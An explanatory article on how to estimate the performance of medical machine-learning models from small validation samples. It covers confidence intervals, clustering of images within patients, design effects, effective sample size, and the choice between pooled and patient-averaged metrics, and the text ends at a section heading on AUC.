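# Estimating the performance of medical machine learning from few patients

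## What a validation figure estimates, and what counts as independent

Medical machine-learning models learn from examples to do clinical tasks such as deciding whether a retinal photograph shows disease, outlining a tumour on a scan or picking out an abnormal heartbeat. Before anyone relies on a model, its developers test it on patients whose data they did not use to build it. They compare its output with a trusted answer, such as a specialist's reading or a biopsy, and publish a figure like "sensitivity 90%". That figure describes the patients tested, but clinicians need to know how the model will perform on future patients, which has to be estimated statistically.

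The samples are usually small. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 102 test cases per task in international medical image analysis competitions held from 2018 to 2023. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 62 for papers on outlining structures at one large 2023 conference. Samples for commercial products are somewhat larger when they are reported. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a stated sample size for 323 of 691 devices cleared in the United States, with a median of 300. Some datasets contain thousands of images, but these may come from a few dozen people.

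### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine learning developers traditionally use a "validation set" to tune a model, for instance to decide when to stop training, whereas in medicine validation means checking that the finished product works. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images and found that 118 used the word for tuning alone, 74 for testing alone and 9 for both. Papers in medical journals were no more likely than others to use it in the medical sense.

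Mistaking a tuning score for a test score can make a model look better than it is. Developers pick the settings that score best on the tuning data, so that score is partly a result of the selection. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that data that influenced any choice remain development data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses "validation" in the medical sense. In its draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency reserves the word for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use, and asks companies not to apply it to training or tuning. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among its priorities for the coming year (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical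 robots next year*). In the medical sense, a validation set is the patients, with all their data, on which a finished model is evaluated.

### The common figures

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to models that output a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The Dice score applies to segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, and ranges from 0 to 1.

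Unlike AUC and the other metrics, Dice can be computed for a single image. Segmentation papers therefore report an average over many images, often with a "±" after it.

### An estimate from 100 patients

Take 100 patients with one image each, none of them connected with any other. Twenty have the disease. The model gets 80 of the 100 right, so its accuracy is 80%.

If the hospital had collected its cases a month later, it would have had a different hundred, and the same model might have classified 76 or 85 of them correctly. The 80% is an estimate of the accuracy the model would show on the whole population of such patients, which nobody ever observes.

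The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value over repeated samples of patients. For a proportion p from n independent patients, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 patients therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% confidence interval, roughly 72% to 88%. If many teams each drew their own 100 patients and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, but no team could tell whether its own interval did.

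If a model gets 80 out of 100 patients right, the interval is about 16 points wide. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes 400 patients. This matters because the FDA draft describes judging a device by comparing the end of its interval with a performance goal set in advance. This model would fail against a goal of 75%, because the lower end of its interval is 72%.

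The sensitivity estimate is less precise because it rests only on the 20 patients with the disease. Suppose the model caught 16 of them, which is again 80%. The simple formula now gives 62% to 98%, but Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, warn against using it when n × p × (1 − p) is below 5, and here it is 3.2. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives 58% to 92%. If the model catches all 20, the simple formula fails because the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Wilson's method gives 84% to 100%.

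The way to judge a method for computing intervals is by its coverage, the share of its intervals that contain the true value. A 95% method whose intervals contain the true value 85% of the time is overconfident, and its intervals may be too narrow or off-centre. A method with too much coverage usually produces intervals that are wider than necessary. A good method has the right coverage and, subject to that, intervals that are as narrow as possible.

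Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, which is never known for real data. André and colleagues therefore used simulation. They took the results of 19 models on each of 24 imaging tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results and treated that distribution as the truth. Then they drew thousands of artificial test sets from it, usually 10,000 at each sample size, computed an interval from each one, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

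The "±" after a Dice score is often misread. Suppose a paper reports "Dice 0.85 ± 0.10" for 100 patients, where 0.10 is the standard deviation between patients. It describes how much the model's performance varies from patient to patient, and testing more patients will not shrink it. The standard error of the average is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.83 to 0.87. Both numbers are useful, but readers can't tell from "±" alone which one a paper is reporting.

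A confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the hospital sent only its clearest scans to the study, the estimate is biased, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

### Finding the independent unit

The arithmetic above assumes that the 100 results are independent. Medical results seldom are, because lesions are grouped within images, images within visits, visits within patients, and patients within hospitals. An object here is whatever the model is scored on, such as an image, a video frame, a lesion or a heartbeat. The independent unit is the level at which one result no longer gives information about another. One workable test is whether learning that the model failed on one object would change a sensible person's prediction for another. If it would, the independent unit is at a higher level.

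Eyes are the standard example. Ying and colleagues took 100 premature infants from a study of remote screening for retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, in which readers graded photographs of both eyes. Ophthalmologists who examined the infants found disease serious enough for referral in at least one eye of 29 infants, and in both eyes of 20. If the two eyes of an infant were unrelated, only about 6 infants would have had it in both. The width of the confidence interval depends on whether the test's errors are also correlated between eyes, and in this sample they were only mildly correlated. Treating the 200 eyes as 200 separate infants gave an interval for sensitivity 20.7 percentage points wide by the simple formula and 22.4 by a more careful one, while two methods that account for the pairing gave 23.2 and 23.9. Having only two eyes per infant limits the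 error that comes from ignoring the pairing.

Neighbouring frames of a surgical video show almost the same picture, so a model that mistakes a vessel for a duct in one frame will probably do so in the next fifty. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on surgical video that ignoring this structure can understate uncertainty and change which algorithm performs best. The independent unit is the operation, which normally means the patient. The same applies to recordings of brain activity (EEG) cut into short stretches. Baygin and colleagues count 600 stretches from 30 people as 30 units for any claim about new people.

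Lesions in one patient share a scanner, a body and often a tumour biology, but there can still be good reason to count them singly. *Prospective comparison of the diagnostic accuracy of 18F-FDG PET/MRI, MRI, CT*, a study of bone metastases in breast cancer, calculated sensitivity per lesion because surgeons and radiotherapists can treat one or a few metastases selectively. It also calculated sensitivity per patient, and adjusted its intervals for lesions that shared a patient.

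That example separates the choice of what to score from the choice of what to count as independent when computing the interval. A study can score each eye and still count each infant as one independent unit. The choice of what to score can change the figure a great deal. *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, a review of AI eye screening in children, cites a smartphone-video study whose sensitivity was 76.7% per frame and 93.3% per patient. The number of independent results cannot be determined from either percentage.

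Investigators sometimes repeat scans on purpose. The FDA draft describes precision studies, which measure the same patient several times to see whether the device gives the same answer with the same operator, or with different operators and machines. Ten scans of one patient are good evidence on that point but hardly any evidence about other patients. When test data contain several observations per patient, the draft recommends intervals that allow for the correlation and notes that intervals that ignore it may be too narrow. How much too narrow depends on how many results each patient has and how similar they are, which statisticians combine in a factor called the design effect.

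For most purposes the patient is the independent unit. All the objects from one patient then form a cluster, and the number of clusters is the first sample size to check. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff and referral habits, so their results are related too, and whether that matters depends on the claim. Patients are still the independent units for a claim about future patients of the same hospital, but hospitals are the independent units for a claim that the model will work in hospitals it has never seen. Baygin and colleagues argue that mixing patients from all the centres into both training and testing won't support the second claim. The evidence for such claims is usually thin. The competition tasks that Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues surveyed used data from a median of one centre, and variation between centres can't be measured with only one. Only 127 of the 691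 cleared devices came with a stated number of sites, and the median was four.

The independent unit also determines which patients count as new. If a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the validation set, the model has in effect already been trained on that patient. Repeating the evaluation with other random splits of the eyes will give consistent, reassuring results, but they will all measure performance on patients the model was trained on.

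### Uncertainty about what?

"Uncertainty" has at least three meanings in the machine-learning literature, and papers that report one can look as if they had reported another.

A model may put the chance that a mole is malignant at 55%, which expresses uncertainty about one patient's prediction. André and colleagues note that much recent work on uncertainty is of this kind, including conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers built to contain the right one a stated share of the time. This kind of estimate helps a doctor decide when to doubt an output, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right overall. A model can attach a sensible probability to every mole while its accuracy, measured on 40 patients, is known only very imprecisely.

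Retraining adds another kind of variation. Training a neural network usually involves chance, in the starting values and in the order of the examples, so running the same recipe five times gives five somewhat different models. Suppose they get 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 of the 100 patients right. A paper might report this as "80 ± 1.6%", which looks like a confidence interval but is about a fifth as wide as the real one. All five models were tested on the same 100 patients, so the spread doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different hundred. It does help researchers judge whether one training recipe beats another by more than luck.

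A hospital buys one trained model with fixed parameters, not the recipe that produced it, and wants to know how far that model's 80% may lie from its true accuracy among patients like the hospital's own. This uncertainty about a fixed model's performance comes from the choice of validation patients, and the interval from 72% to 88% expresses it. Variation between the models a recipe produces is a separate matter, and either source of variation can be large while the other is small. Baygin and colleagues explain that a recipe that gives nearly identical models every time still gets an imprecise score from a small validation set, while a large validation set can give a precise estimate of a recipe's average error even if its models differ a lot.

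When there are too few patients to set some aside for testing, researchers can use cross-validation. They split the data into folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. Each fold tests a different model, so the combined figure mixes chance differences between patients with the effects of retraining. The models also share most of their training data, which makes the fold scores correlated, so the standard deviation between folds does not directly measure the uncertainty from either source.

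## Why more images do not replace more patients

Suppose a team tests a finished model on 2,000 images, 100 from each of 20 patients, and it classifies 90% of the images correctly. If the images were all independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/2,000) = 0.0067, and the 95% interval would extend 1.3 percentage points either side of 90%. An interval computed as if every object were independent is called a naive interval. This one would be right for 2,000 patients with one image each, but it is several times too narrow for 20 patients with 100 images each.

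### Splitting the variance

Each patient has their own accuracy, the share of images the model would classify correctly given unlimited images of that patient. It might be 99% for someone with typical anatomy and sharp scans, and 60% for someone with a metal implant. The team's 90% can therefore differ from the true accuracy over all patients because of which 20 patients the team drew and which 100 images it took of each.

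Let B be the variance of the patients' own accuracies (between patients), and W the variance of single results around the accuracy of the patient they came from (within patients). Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. A study with K patients and m images each averages K patient accuracies and Km image-level deviations, so:

Variance of the estimate = B/K + W/(Km)

Adding images per patient raises m, which shrinks W/(Km) but does not change B/K. With unlimited images, W/(Km) would disappear and the team would know exactly how accurate the model is on each of its 20 patients, but the uncertainty from having only 20 patients would remain.

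The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-patient share of the total variance, B/(B + W). For results that are either right or wrong, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy. If ρ = 0.3, then B = 0.027 and W = 0.063. With 20 patients, B/K is 0.00135 and W/(Km) is 0.00003, so the choice of patients accounts for about 98% of the variance of the estimated accuracy. The standard error is 0.037, which gives a 95% interval of 90% ± 7.3 points, or about 83% to 97%. This interval is slightly too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 is a little too small for 20 patients.

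If the team labels another 100 images from each patient, 2,000 in total, the half-width of its interval falls from 7.3 points to 7.2. If it instead labels the same number of images from 20 new patients, the half-width falls to 5.2.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

Writing σ² for the total variance, B is ρσ² and W is (1 − ρ)σ². Putting these into the formula and rearranging gives:

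Variance of the estimate = σ²/(Km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The naive calculation uses only the part before the bracket. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The term comes from survey statistics, where interviewers often question several people in one neighbourhood. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. An interval's width grows with the square root of the variance, so the correct interval is √30.7 ≈ 5.5 times as wide as the naive one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) gives a milder case, in which a design effect of 1.5 widens an interval by about 22.5%.

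Counting pairs gives the same result and shows why the factor gets so large. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves the formula this way for repeated answers from one language model. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. One patient's 100 images have 100 variances and 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair's covariance is 0.3 of a variance. The total is 100 + 2,970 = 3,070, compared with 100 for independent images. A modest correlation increases the variance so much in a large cluster because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images.

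Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would have been equally informative:

Effective sample size = Km/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The team's 2,000 images are worth about 65 independent ones. As the number of images per patient, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches K/ρ but never exceeds it, so 20 patients with ρ = 0.3 can't be worth more than 67 independent images, or 3.3 (1/ρ) per patient. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many human ratings it takes to compare language models, solves the equation for the number of observations needed from a single cluster to reach a given effective size. With ρ = 0.3, it takes 21 images of a patient to equal 3 independent ones and 231 to equal 3.3, and no number of images will equal 4.

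The formulas give these results for other ways of collecting the data, all with 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.3:

| Patients | Images per patient | Total images | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 13.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 60.7 | 66 | 7.2 |
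| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 15.7 | 127 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 30.7 | 130 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 541 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.3 |

Several images per patient do help at first. With 20 patients, going from one image each to ten cuts the half-width from 13.1 points to 8.0. Going from ten to 100, which adds 1,800 images, cuts it by only another 0.7 of a point. A team that can label 2,000 images does far better with ten from each of 200 patients, if it can find that many.

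For sensitivity, K is the number of patients who have the disease. If only 6 of the 20 patients have it, and the model's sensitivity is 90% with the same ρ, then B/K is 0.027/6 and the half-width can't fall below about 13 points, however many diseased images those 6 people supply. The same algebra applies to a Dice score if the variance of the scores replaces p(1 − p). *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) investigates by simulation how well intervals for clustered data perform.

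### What a ρ of 0.3 looks like

In the example, a correlation of 0.3 means that the model's accuracy on individual patients has a standard deviation of √0.027 = 0.164, or about 16 points, around an average of 90%. That is a wide spread, although people used to reading correlations may consider 0.3 weak. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the spread has to be lopsided. For example, sixteen patients at 98% and four at 58% would give almost exactly this standard deviation.

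This also makes the wide interval easier to believe. If a fifth of all patients are hard for the model, a sample of 20 will contain four of them on average, but samples with two or six are common, regardless of the number of images. The team would have measured 94% with two hard patients and 86% with six.

At a fixed overall accuracy, ρ is proportional to the square of the standard deviation of accuracy across patients. At 90% accuracy, a standard deviation of 5 points gives a ρ of about 0.03, and 10 points gives 0.11. Anglin used a standard deviation of 10 points to simulate text classifiers and called the resulting correlation moderate. The largest possible standard deviation is 30 points, which gives a ρ of 1. In that case, the model is right about every image from 90% of patients and wrong about every image from the other 10%.

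A real model's accuracy can vary greatly from person to person. *EEG-Based Classification of Hypnotic Susceptibility Using Two-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its networks classified some people with high accuracy and others at close to chance, with few in between. If half the people in such a study were at 95% accuracy and half at 50%, ρ would be about 0.25, so a ρ in this range can describe a model that works for some people and is useless for others.

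### Where the correlation comes from

*Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) attributes the correlation between one patient's images to shared anatomy, acquisition geometry and pathology. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumour in every view. A faint, early cancer is faint in each slice that crosses it, so a model that misses it in one slice will probably miss it in the next. Bad positioning spoils a whole series of images, and a poor probe angle degrades every frame of an ultrasound examination.

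The reference standard also adds correlation between results from the same patient. If one radiologist outlines all of a patient's lesions generously, the model's Dice scores for that patient all drop, even though its segmentations are the same.

Patients at one hospital share some of these causes too, and Baygin and colleagues warn about data with several such levels of clustering. For a claim about hospitals in general, the variance gains another term, A/S, where A is the variance between hospitals' accuracies and S is the number of hospitals:

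Variance of the estimate = A/S + B/K + W/(Km)

Adding patients at the same hospital does nothing to A/S, just as adding images of the same patient does nothing to B/K.

### Measured values of ρ

Estimating ρ means comparing how much results vary between patients with how much they vary within them. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) uses the standard estimator:

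ρ = (MSb − MSw)/[MSb + (m₀ − 1)MSw]

MSw, the mean square within patients, is the average squared distance between a result and its patient's mean, with a small correction for the number of patients. MSb, the mean square between patients, is the average squared distance between a patient's mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the number of images per patient. If every patient has the same number of images, m₀ is that number. Otherwise m₀ is (N − Σmᵢ²/N)/(K − 1), where mᵢ is the number of images from patient i, N is the total number of images and K is the number of patients. In the running example MSb would be around 2.76 and MSw around 0.063, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

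There are few estimates of how similar a medical model's errors are within the same patient. One reason is that many studies ignore this clustering. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, a review of models that find tooth decay, reports that many of the studies it included treated several teeth, surfaces or images from one person as independent. Other studies lack the data to calculate the similarity. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* had no record linking images to patients, so neither the number of images per patient nor the similarity of their results could be calculated.

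The infant eye study by Ying and colleagues reports full counts, so the correlation between a patient's two eyes can be calculated for human readers of diagnostic images. Among the 20 infants with serious disease in both eyes, the readers caught the disease in both eyes of 16 infants, one eye of 3 and neither eye of 1, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. Among the 71 infants with no serious disease, the correlation for false alarms is about 0.41. These values are rough, since the first depends on just four infants with a missed eye.

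In the same study, the agreement between a patient's two eyes on disease status, measured by kappa (a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.76, far above either figure for the readers' errors. A published ρ for the presence of disease is therefore a poor substitute for a ρ for errors. The breast biopsy study instead measured how similar the model's predictions were for different slides from one patient. High similarity is desirable there, because the prediction shouldn't depend on which slide the laboratory scanned. But each patient either responds to treatment or doesn't, so a model that gives the same prediction for all of a patient's slides is right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the extra slides add no evidence about its accuracy.

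Measurements from outside medical imaging show how far the value can range:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of language models on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ for correct answers within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91. The design effect was about 40, and thousands of questions were worth only 127 to 133 independent ones. For a model with 75% accuracy, the half-width of the interval went from 1.2 points to 7.5. None of the four closest comparisons between leading models was statistically significant once the analysis counted rules and not questions.
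- *Bayesian Inference of Psychometric Variables From Brain and Behavior* (2026) estimated a design effect of about 55 for sessions of 270 trials each, so a session was worth about 5 independent trials. That implies a ρ of about 0.2. It describes the recorded data, not the errors of a model.
- Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated ρ for 112 characteristics of patients grouped by practice. The median was 0.0185, and the highest was 0.288, for whether patients had had a recent creatinine test (a blood test of kidney function).

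The diabetes figures describe patients within practices, so they do not apply to images within patients, but they are a useful hint about hospitals. The characteristics that clustered most were things a practice does the same way for everybody, such as ordering tests on time, while arthritis and kidney disease hardly clustered. A model's errors might cluster by hospital in the same way, with routines and equipment mattering more than the patients' biology. Even if ρ between patients of one hospital were 0.0185, testing more of its patients could never provide more information about hospitals in general than 54 independent patients would.

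Any estimate of ρ is uncertain. Littenberg and MacLean's highest value came from 8,808 patients in 73 practices, but its 95% interval ran from 0.203 to 0.373. An estimate from 20 patients is much less certain, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with other plausible values of ρ. The half-width in the running example would be 6.0 points if ρ were 0.2 and 8.4 points if it were 0.4.

People who borrow a value from another study should borrow ρ, not the design effect. Design effects depend on the number of people per cluster, so they do not carry over easily to other settings, according to *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, which lists values for 39 characteristics.

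### When clustering does little harm

Clustering matters little when (m − 1)ρ is well below 1, which requires few objects per patient, a low ρ, or both. The infants contribute few eyes each, and their ρ for sensitivity is about the same as in the running example. Allowing for the nine infants with only one diseased eye, the design effect is about 1.25, so the interval should be about 12% wider than the naive one. Ying and colleagues found the same difference between the simple formula and one of their adjusted methods. With 100 images per infant, the same ρ would have given a design effect of almost 32.

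Even a low ρ can produce a large design effect if the clusters are large. In Littenberg and MacLean's data, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, had a ρ of only 0.055 within practices, but with about 118 patients per practice the design effect was about 7.5. Similarly, if each patient contributes thousands of heartbeats, the naive confidence interval for a model's accuracy can be misleadingly narrow even when accuracy barely differs between patients.

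Between these extremes, the effective sample size is larger than the number of patients and smaller than the number of objects. Counting 600 stretches of EEG from 30 people as 30 units is therefore a safe simplification. Baygin and colleagues work through that example with ρ = 0.6 and get an effective size of 48.4. It would be 30 only if ρ were 1.

### When patients contribute unequal numbers

The formulas so far assume that every patient contributes the same number of images. Hospital data are rarely so tidy, because sicker patients have more scans and longer stays. If patient i contributes mᵢ images and every image counts equally in the final figure (a pooled estimate), the design effect becomes:

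Design effect = 1 + (m′ − 1)ρ, where m′ = Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ

Squaring gives more weight to patients with many images, so m′ is always at least as large as the average number of images per patient. It equals that average multiplied by (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the patients' image counts divided by their average.

Suppose the 2,000 images still come from 20 patients, but two intensive-care patients contribute 550 each and the other 18 contribute 50 each. The average is still 100 images per patient, but m′ is 325 and the design effect is 98.2. The effective sample size falls from 65 to 20, and the half-width rises from 7.3 points to 13.0. One image from each of 20 patients would give about the same precision. Two patients contribute more than half the images, so the pooled accuracy drops sharply if the model does badly on either of them.

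Anglin describes the average cluster size as a reasonable approximation when sizes differ, which is true if they differ moderately. In Anglin's simulation, with about 30 texts per person and a standard deviation of 5, m′ is 30.8, a negligible difference from the average. For the two intensive-care patients, using the average would give a design effect of 30.7, less than a third of the real one. Computing m′ requires only the number of images from each patient, so there is little reason to use the average.

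### Correlation that fades

Using a single ρ for all pairs of images assumes that the first and last frames of a recording are as similar as two neighbouring frames. This is reasonable if the similarity comes from something permanent, such as a patient's anatomy, but much of the correlation in videos and long recordings is temporary. For example, a model may fail for a few seconds while smoke obscures the surgeon's view.

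The design effect still applies when some pairs of frames are more correlated than others, because it depends only on the average correlation over all pairs. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), a study of medical segmentation models that fail on the same cases, notes that the effective-size formula is exact with the mean pairwise correlation when the variances are equal, even if the individual correlations differ. The same algebra applies to images. With 100 frames per patient, most pairs are far apart, so if correlation falls towards zero with distance, the average is low even when neighbouring frames are almost identical.

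Suppose neighbouring frames correlate at 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 for each further frame between them. Frames two apart correlate at 0.81, frames ten apart at 0.35, and frames fifty apart at less than 0.01. The average over all pairs of 100 frames is about 0.16, which gives a design effect of 17.2. It would be 90.1 if all pairs correlated at 0.9. For 20 patients with 100 frames each and 90% accuracy, the half-width is 5.5 points. This is narrower than the 7.3 points in the running example, even though no pair of images there correlated above 0.3.

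New frames are informative only if they are far enough in time from the old ones for the correlation to have faded. If the team records each operation for twice as long at the same frame rate, each patient has 200 frames instead of 100 and the design effect hardly changes (18.1), so the half-width falls from 5.5 points to 4.0. If the team doubles the frame rate instead, each patient also has 200 frames, but neighbouring frames are more alike and the effective sample size stays at about 116.

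The correlation between frames from the same patient rarely falls to zero, because the anatomy remains the same even after smoke clears. If the correlation fell from 0.9 to a permanent 0.1, K patients would be equivalent to at most K/0.1 independent frames, however long the recordings. For 20 patients, that limit is 200 frames.

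## Choosing the quantity: per object, per image or per patient

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about a particular quantity, so whoever computes one has to choose the quantity first. With several results per patient, there is more than one reasonable choice.

Suppose a model looks for lesions in six patients who have 80 lesions between them:

| Patient | Lesions present | Lesions found | Sensitivity |
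|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| E | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| F | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The pooled estimate counts every lesion equally. The model found 68 of 80, so the pooled sensitivity is 0.85. The patient-averaged estimate is the mean of the six percentages in the last column, which is 0.81.

Patient A has half of all the lesions, so A has half the weight in the pooled estimate but only a sixth in the patient average. If the model had found 8 of A's lesions instead of 38, the pooled sensitivity would have dropped to 0.48 and the patient average to 0.68.

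Neither estimate is a mistake. They answer different questions, and the same six patients can answer at least two more:

| Question | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all the lesions in patients like these will the model find? | Pooled sensitivity | 85% |
| What share of one patient's lesions will it find, on average? | Patient-averaged sensitivity | 81% |
| How often will it find at least one lesion in a patient who has some? | Patients with any lesion found | 6 of 6 (100%) |
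| How often will it find every lesion a patient has? | Patients with all lesions found | 2 of 6 (33%) |

A doctor who needs one lesion to biopsy can use the 100% figure, while a radiotherapist who wants to treat every metastasis needs the 33%. The pooled figure suits anyone counting lesions across many patients, such as a laboratory estimating how many its software will miss in a year. The patient average is the best single estimate for the next patient, though that patient could be like C.

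### Images and the rule that combines them

Scoring by image falls between scoring by object and scoring by patient. A developer might count an image as detected if the model flags any lesion in it, which makes sense when the software is used to choose which images a radiologist opens first. An image with ten lesions then counts as much as an image with one.

The usual simple rule for combining image results is to flag a patient if any image is flagged. This gives the model many chances to catch a sick patient, but also many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the model wrongly flags 1% of healthy images and each healthy patient has 100 images. If the false alarms occur independently, the specificity is 99% per image but only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, per patient. In practice false alarms tend to cluster in a few patients, so the per-patient specificity is usually higher than this, but the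 per-image figure alone isn't enough to work out how much higher.

### When the number of lesions is related to the difficulty

The gap between the pooled and patient-averaged estimates has an exact formula. If patient i has mᵢ lesions and the model finds a share pᵢ of them, then:

Pooled estimate − patient average = Cov(m, p)/m̄

Here m̄ is the average number of lesions per patient, and Cov(m, p) is the covariance, which is the average over patients of (mᵢ − m̄)(pᵢ − p̄), where p̄ is the patient average. For the six patients, Cov(m, p)/m̄ is 0.556/13.3, or about 0.04, which is the difference between the pooled estimate of 0.85 and the patient average of 0.81. The two estimates agree when the number of lesions is uncorrelated with the model's performance. The pooled estimate is higher if the model tends to do better on patients with many lesions, and lower if it tends to do worse on them.

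Statisticians call cluster size informative when the results depend on how many objects a cluster has. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the examples of a dental study, in which patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse ones, and of toxicology, where the animals most sensitive to a poison may have smaller litters and more deformed pups. In medical imaging the relationship could go either way, because a patient with forty metastases may have large, obvious ones or tiny, scattered ones that any reader would struggle with.

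Informative cluster size makes the pooled estimate harder to apply to another hospital. If the next hospital's patients all had ten lesions each, and the same model found the same shares of them as in patients A to F, its pooled sensitivity there would be 0.81 instead of 0.85.

The choice also depends on why some patients have more objects than others. The number of lesions reflects the disease, so "all lesions in patients like these" is a meaningful population. But the number of video frames per patient often depends on how long the camera ran or how many frames a research assistant exported. A pooled estimate over those frames weights patients in a way specific to that dataset, so the patient average is easier to defend.

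### Resampling and weighting

Hoffman, Weinberg and Sen (2002), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed a way to keep large clusters from dominating the estimate. The analyst draws one object at random from each patient, computes the metric on that sample, repeats this many times and averages the results. With the six patients, each draw contains six lesions. The model found the lesion drawn from A in 95% of draws, the one from C in only 20%, and so on, so the long-run average is 0.81.

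An approach that takes less computation is to keep all the objects and weight each one by one divided by the number its patient has. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* reports that the two approaches are equivalent in large samples. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, explain that the result with these weights describes a typical object from a typical patient, whereas the result with equal weights describes the population of all objects.

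For sensitivity, the weighted result is the patient average, so simulation is unnecessary. Resampling or weighting is more useful for a metric like the positive predictive value, the share of the model's alarms that are correct, because this metric is undefined for a patient in whom the model raised no alarm.

If two patients have 100 images each, one with 50 diseased images and the other with only one, weighting every image by 1/100 gives the first patient 50 times as much influence on the sensitivity as the second. A patient-averaged sensitivity must instead divide by each patient's number of diseased images, and a patient-averaged specificity by the number of healthy ones. The review describes a general version, in which each object's weight is one over the number of objects in its cluster that share its category.

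Weighting cannot recover objects that never entered the dataset. Seaman and colleagues distinguish values that somebody could have measured from values that do not exist, such as the health of a tooth that has fallen out. Leaving out lost teeth is reasonable if the claim is about the teeth people still have. A blurred scan that the software refused to process is different, because the patient still needed a result. If patients with many refused scans are also the difficult cases, both the pooled estimate and the patient average will be too high.

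Some methods for computing intervals assume that cluster size is uninformative. *Beyond Point Estimates* derives intervals for pooled accuracy, sensitivity and other metrics from the counts of correct and incorrect results. It assumes that every object has the same expected result, whichever patient it came from. It also assumes an upper limit on cluster size, so that no single patient dominates. Patients A and C cast doubt on the first assumption, and patient A also casts some doubt on the second.

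### Published work uses both

Two analyses can both account for clustering by patient and still estimate different quantities. *CHARTER* (2026), an evaluation of pathology models, averages each patient's results into one rate and then averages those rates, giving every patient equal weight. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of decisions based on obstetric and gynaecological health records, divides correct decisions by total decisions, so patients with more decision points count for more. Both compute their intervals by resampling whole patients. A reader who saw only "accuracy, with patient-level intervals" could not tell which average was used.

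Averaging per patient also requires knowing which patient each object came from. One dataset in *CHARTER* has no patient identifiers, so the evaluation had to use slides as the units instead.

Clinical research in general often leaves this choice unstated. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials* reviews trials that assign whole groups (clusters), such as clinics, to a treatment. In 11 of them, the analysis could have targeted either the average individual or the average cluster, and none of the 11 clearly stated which. Only three trials in the review gave the size of each cluster, so readers usually could not check whether the choice mattered.

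### AUC mixes two kinds of comparison

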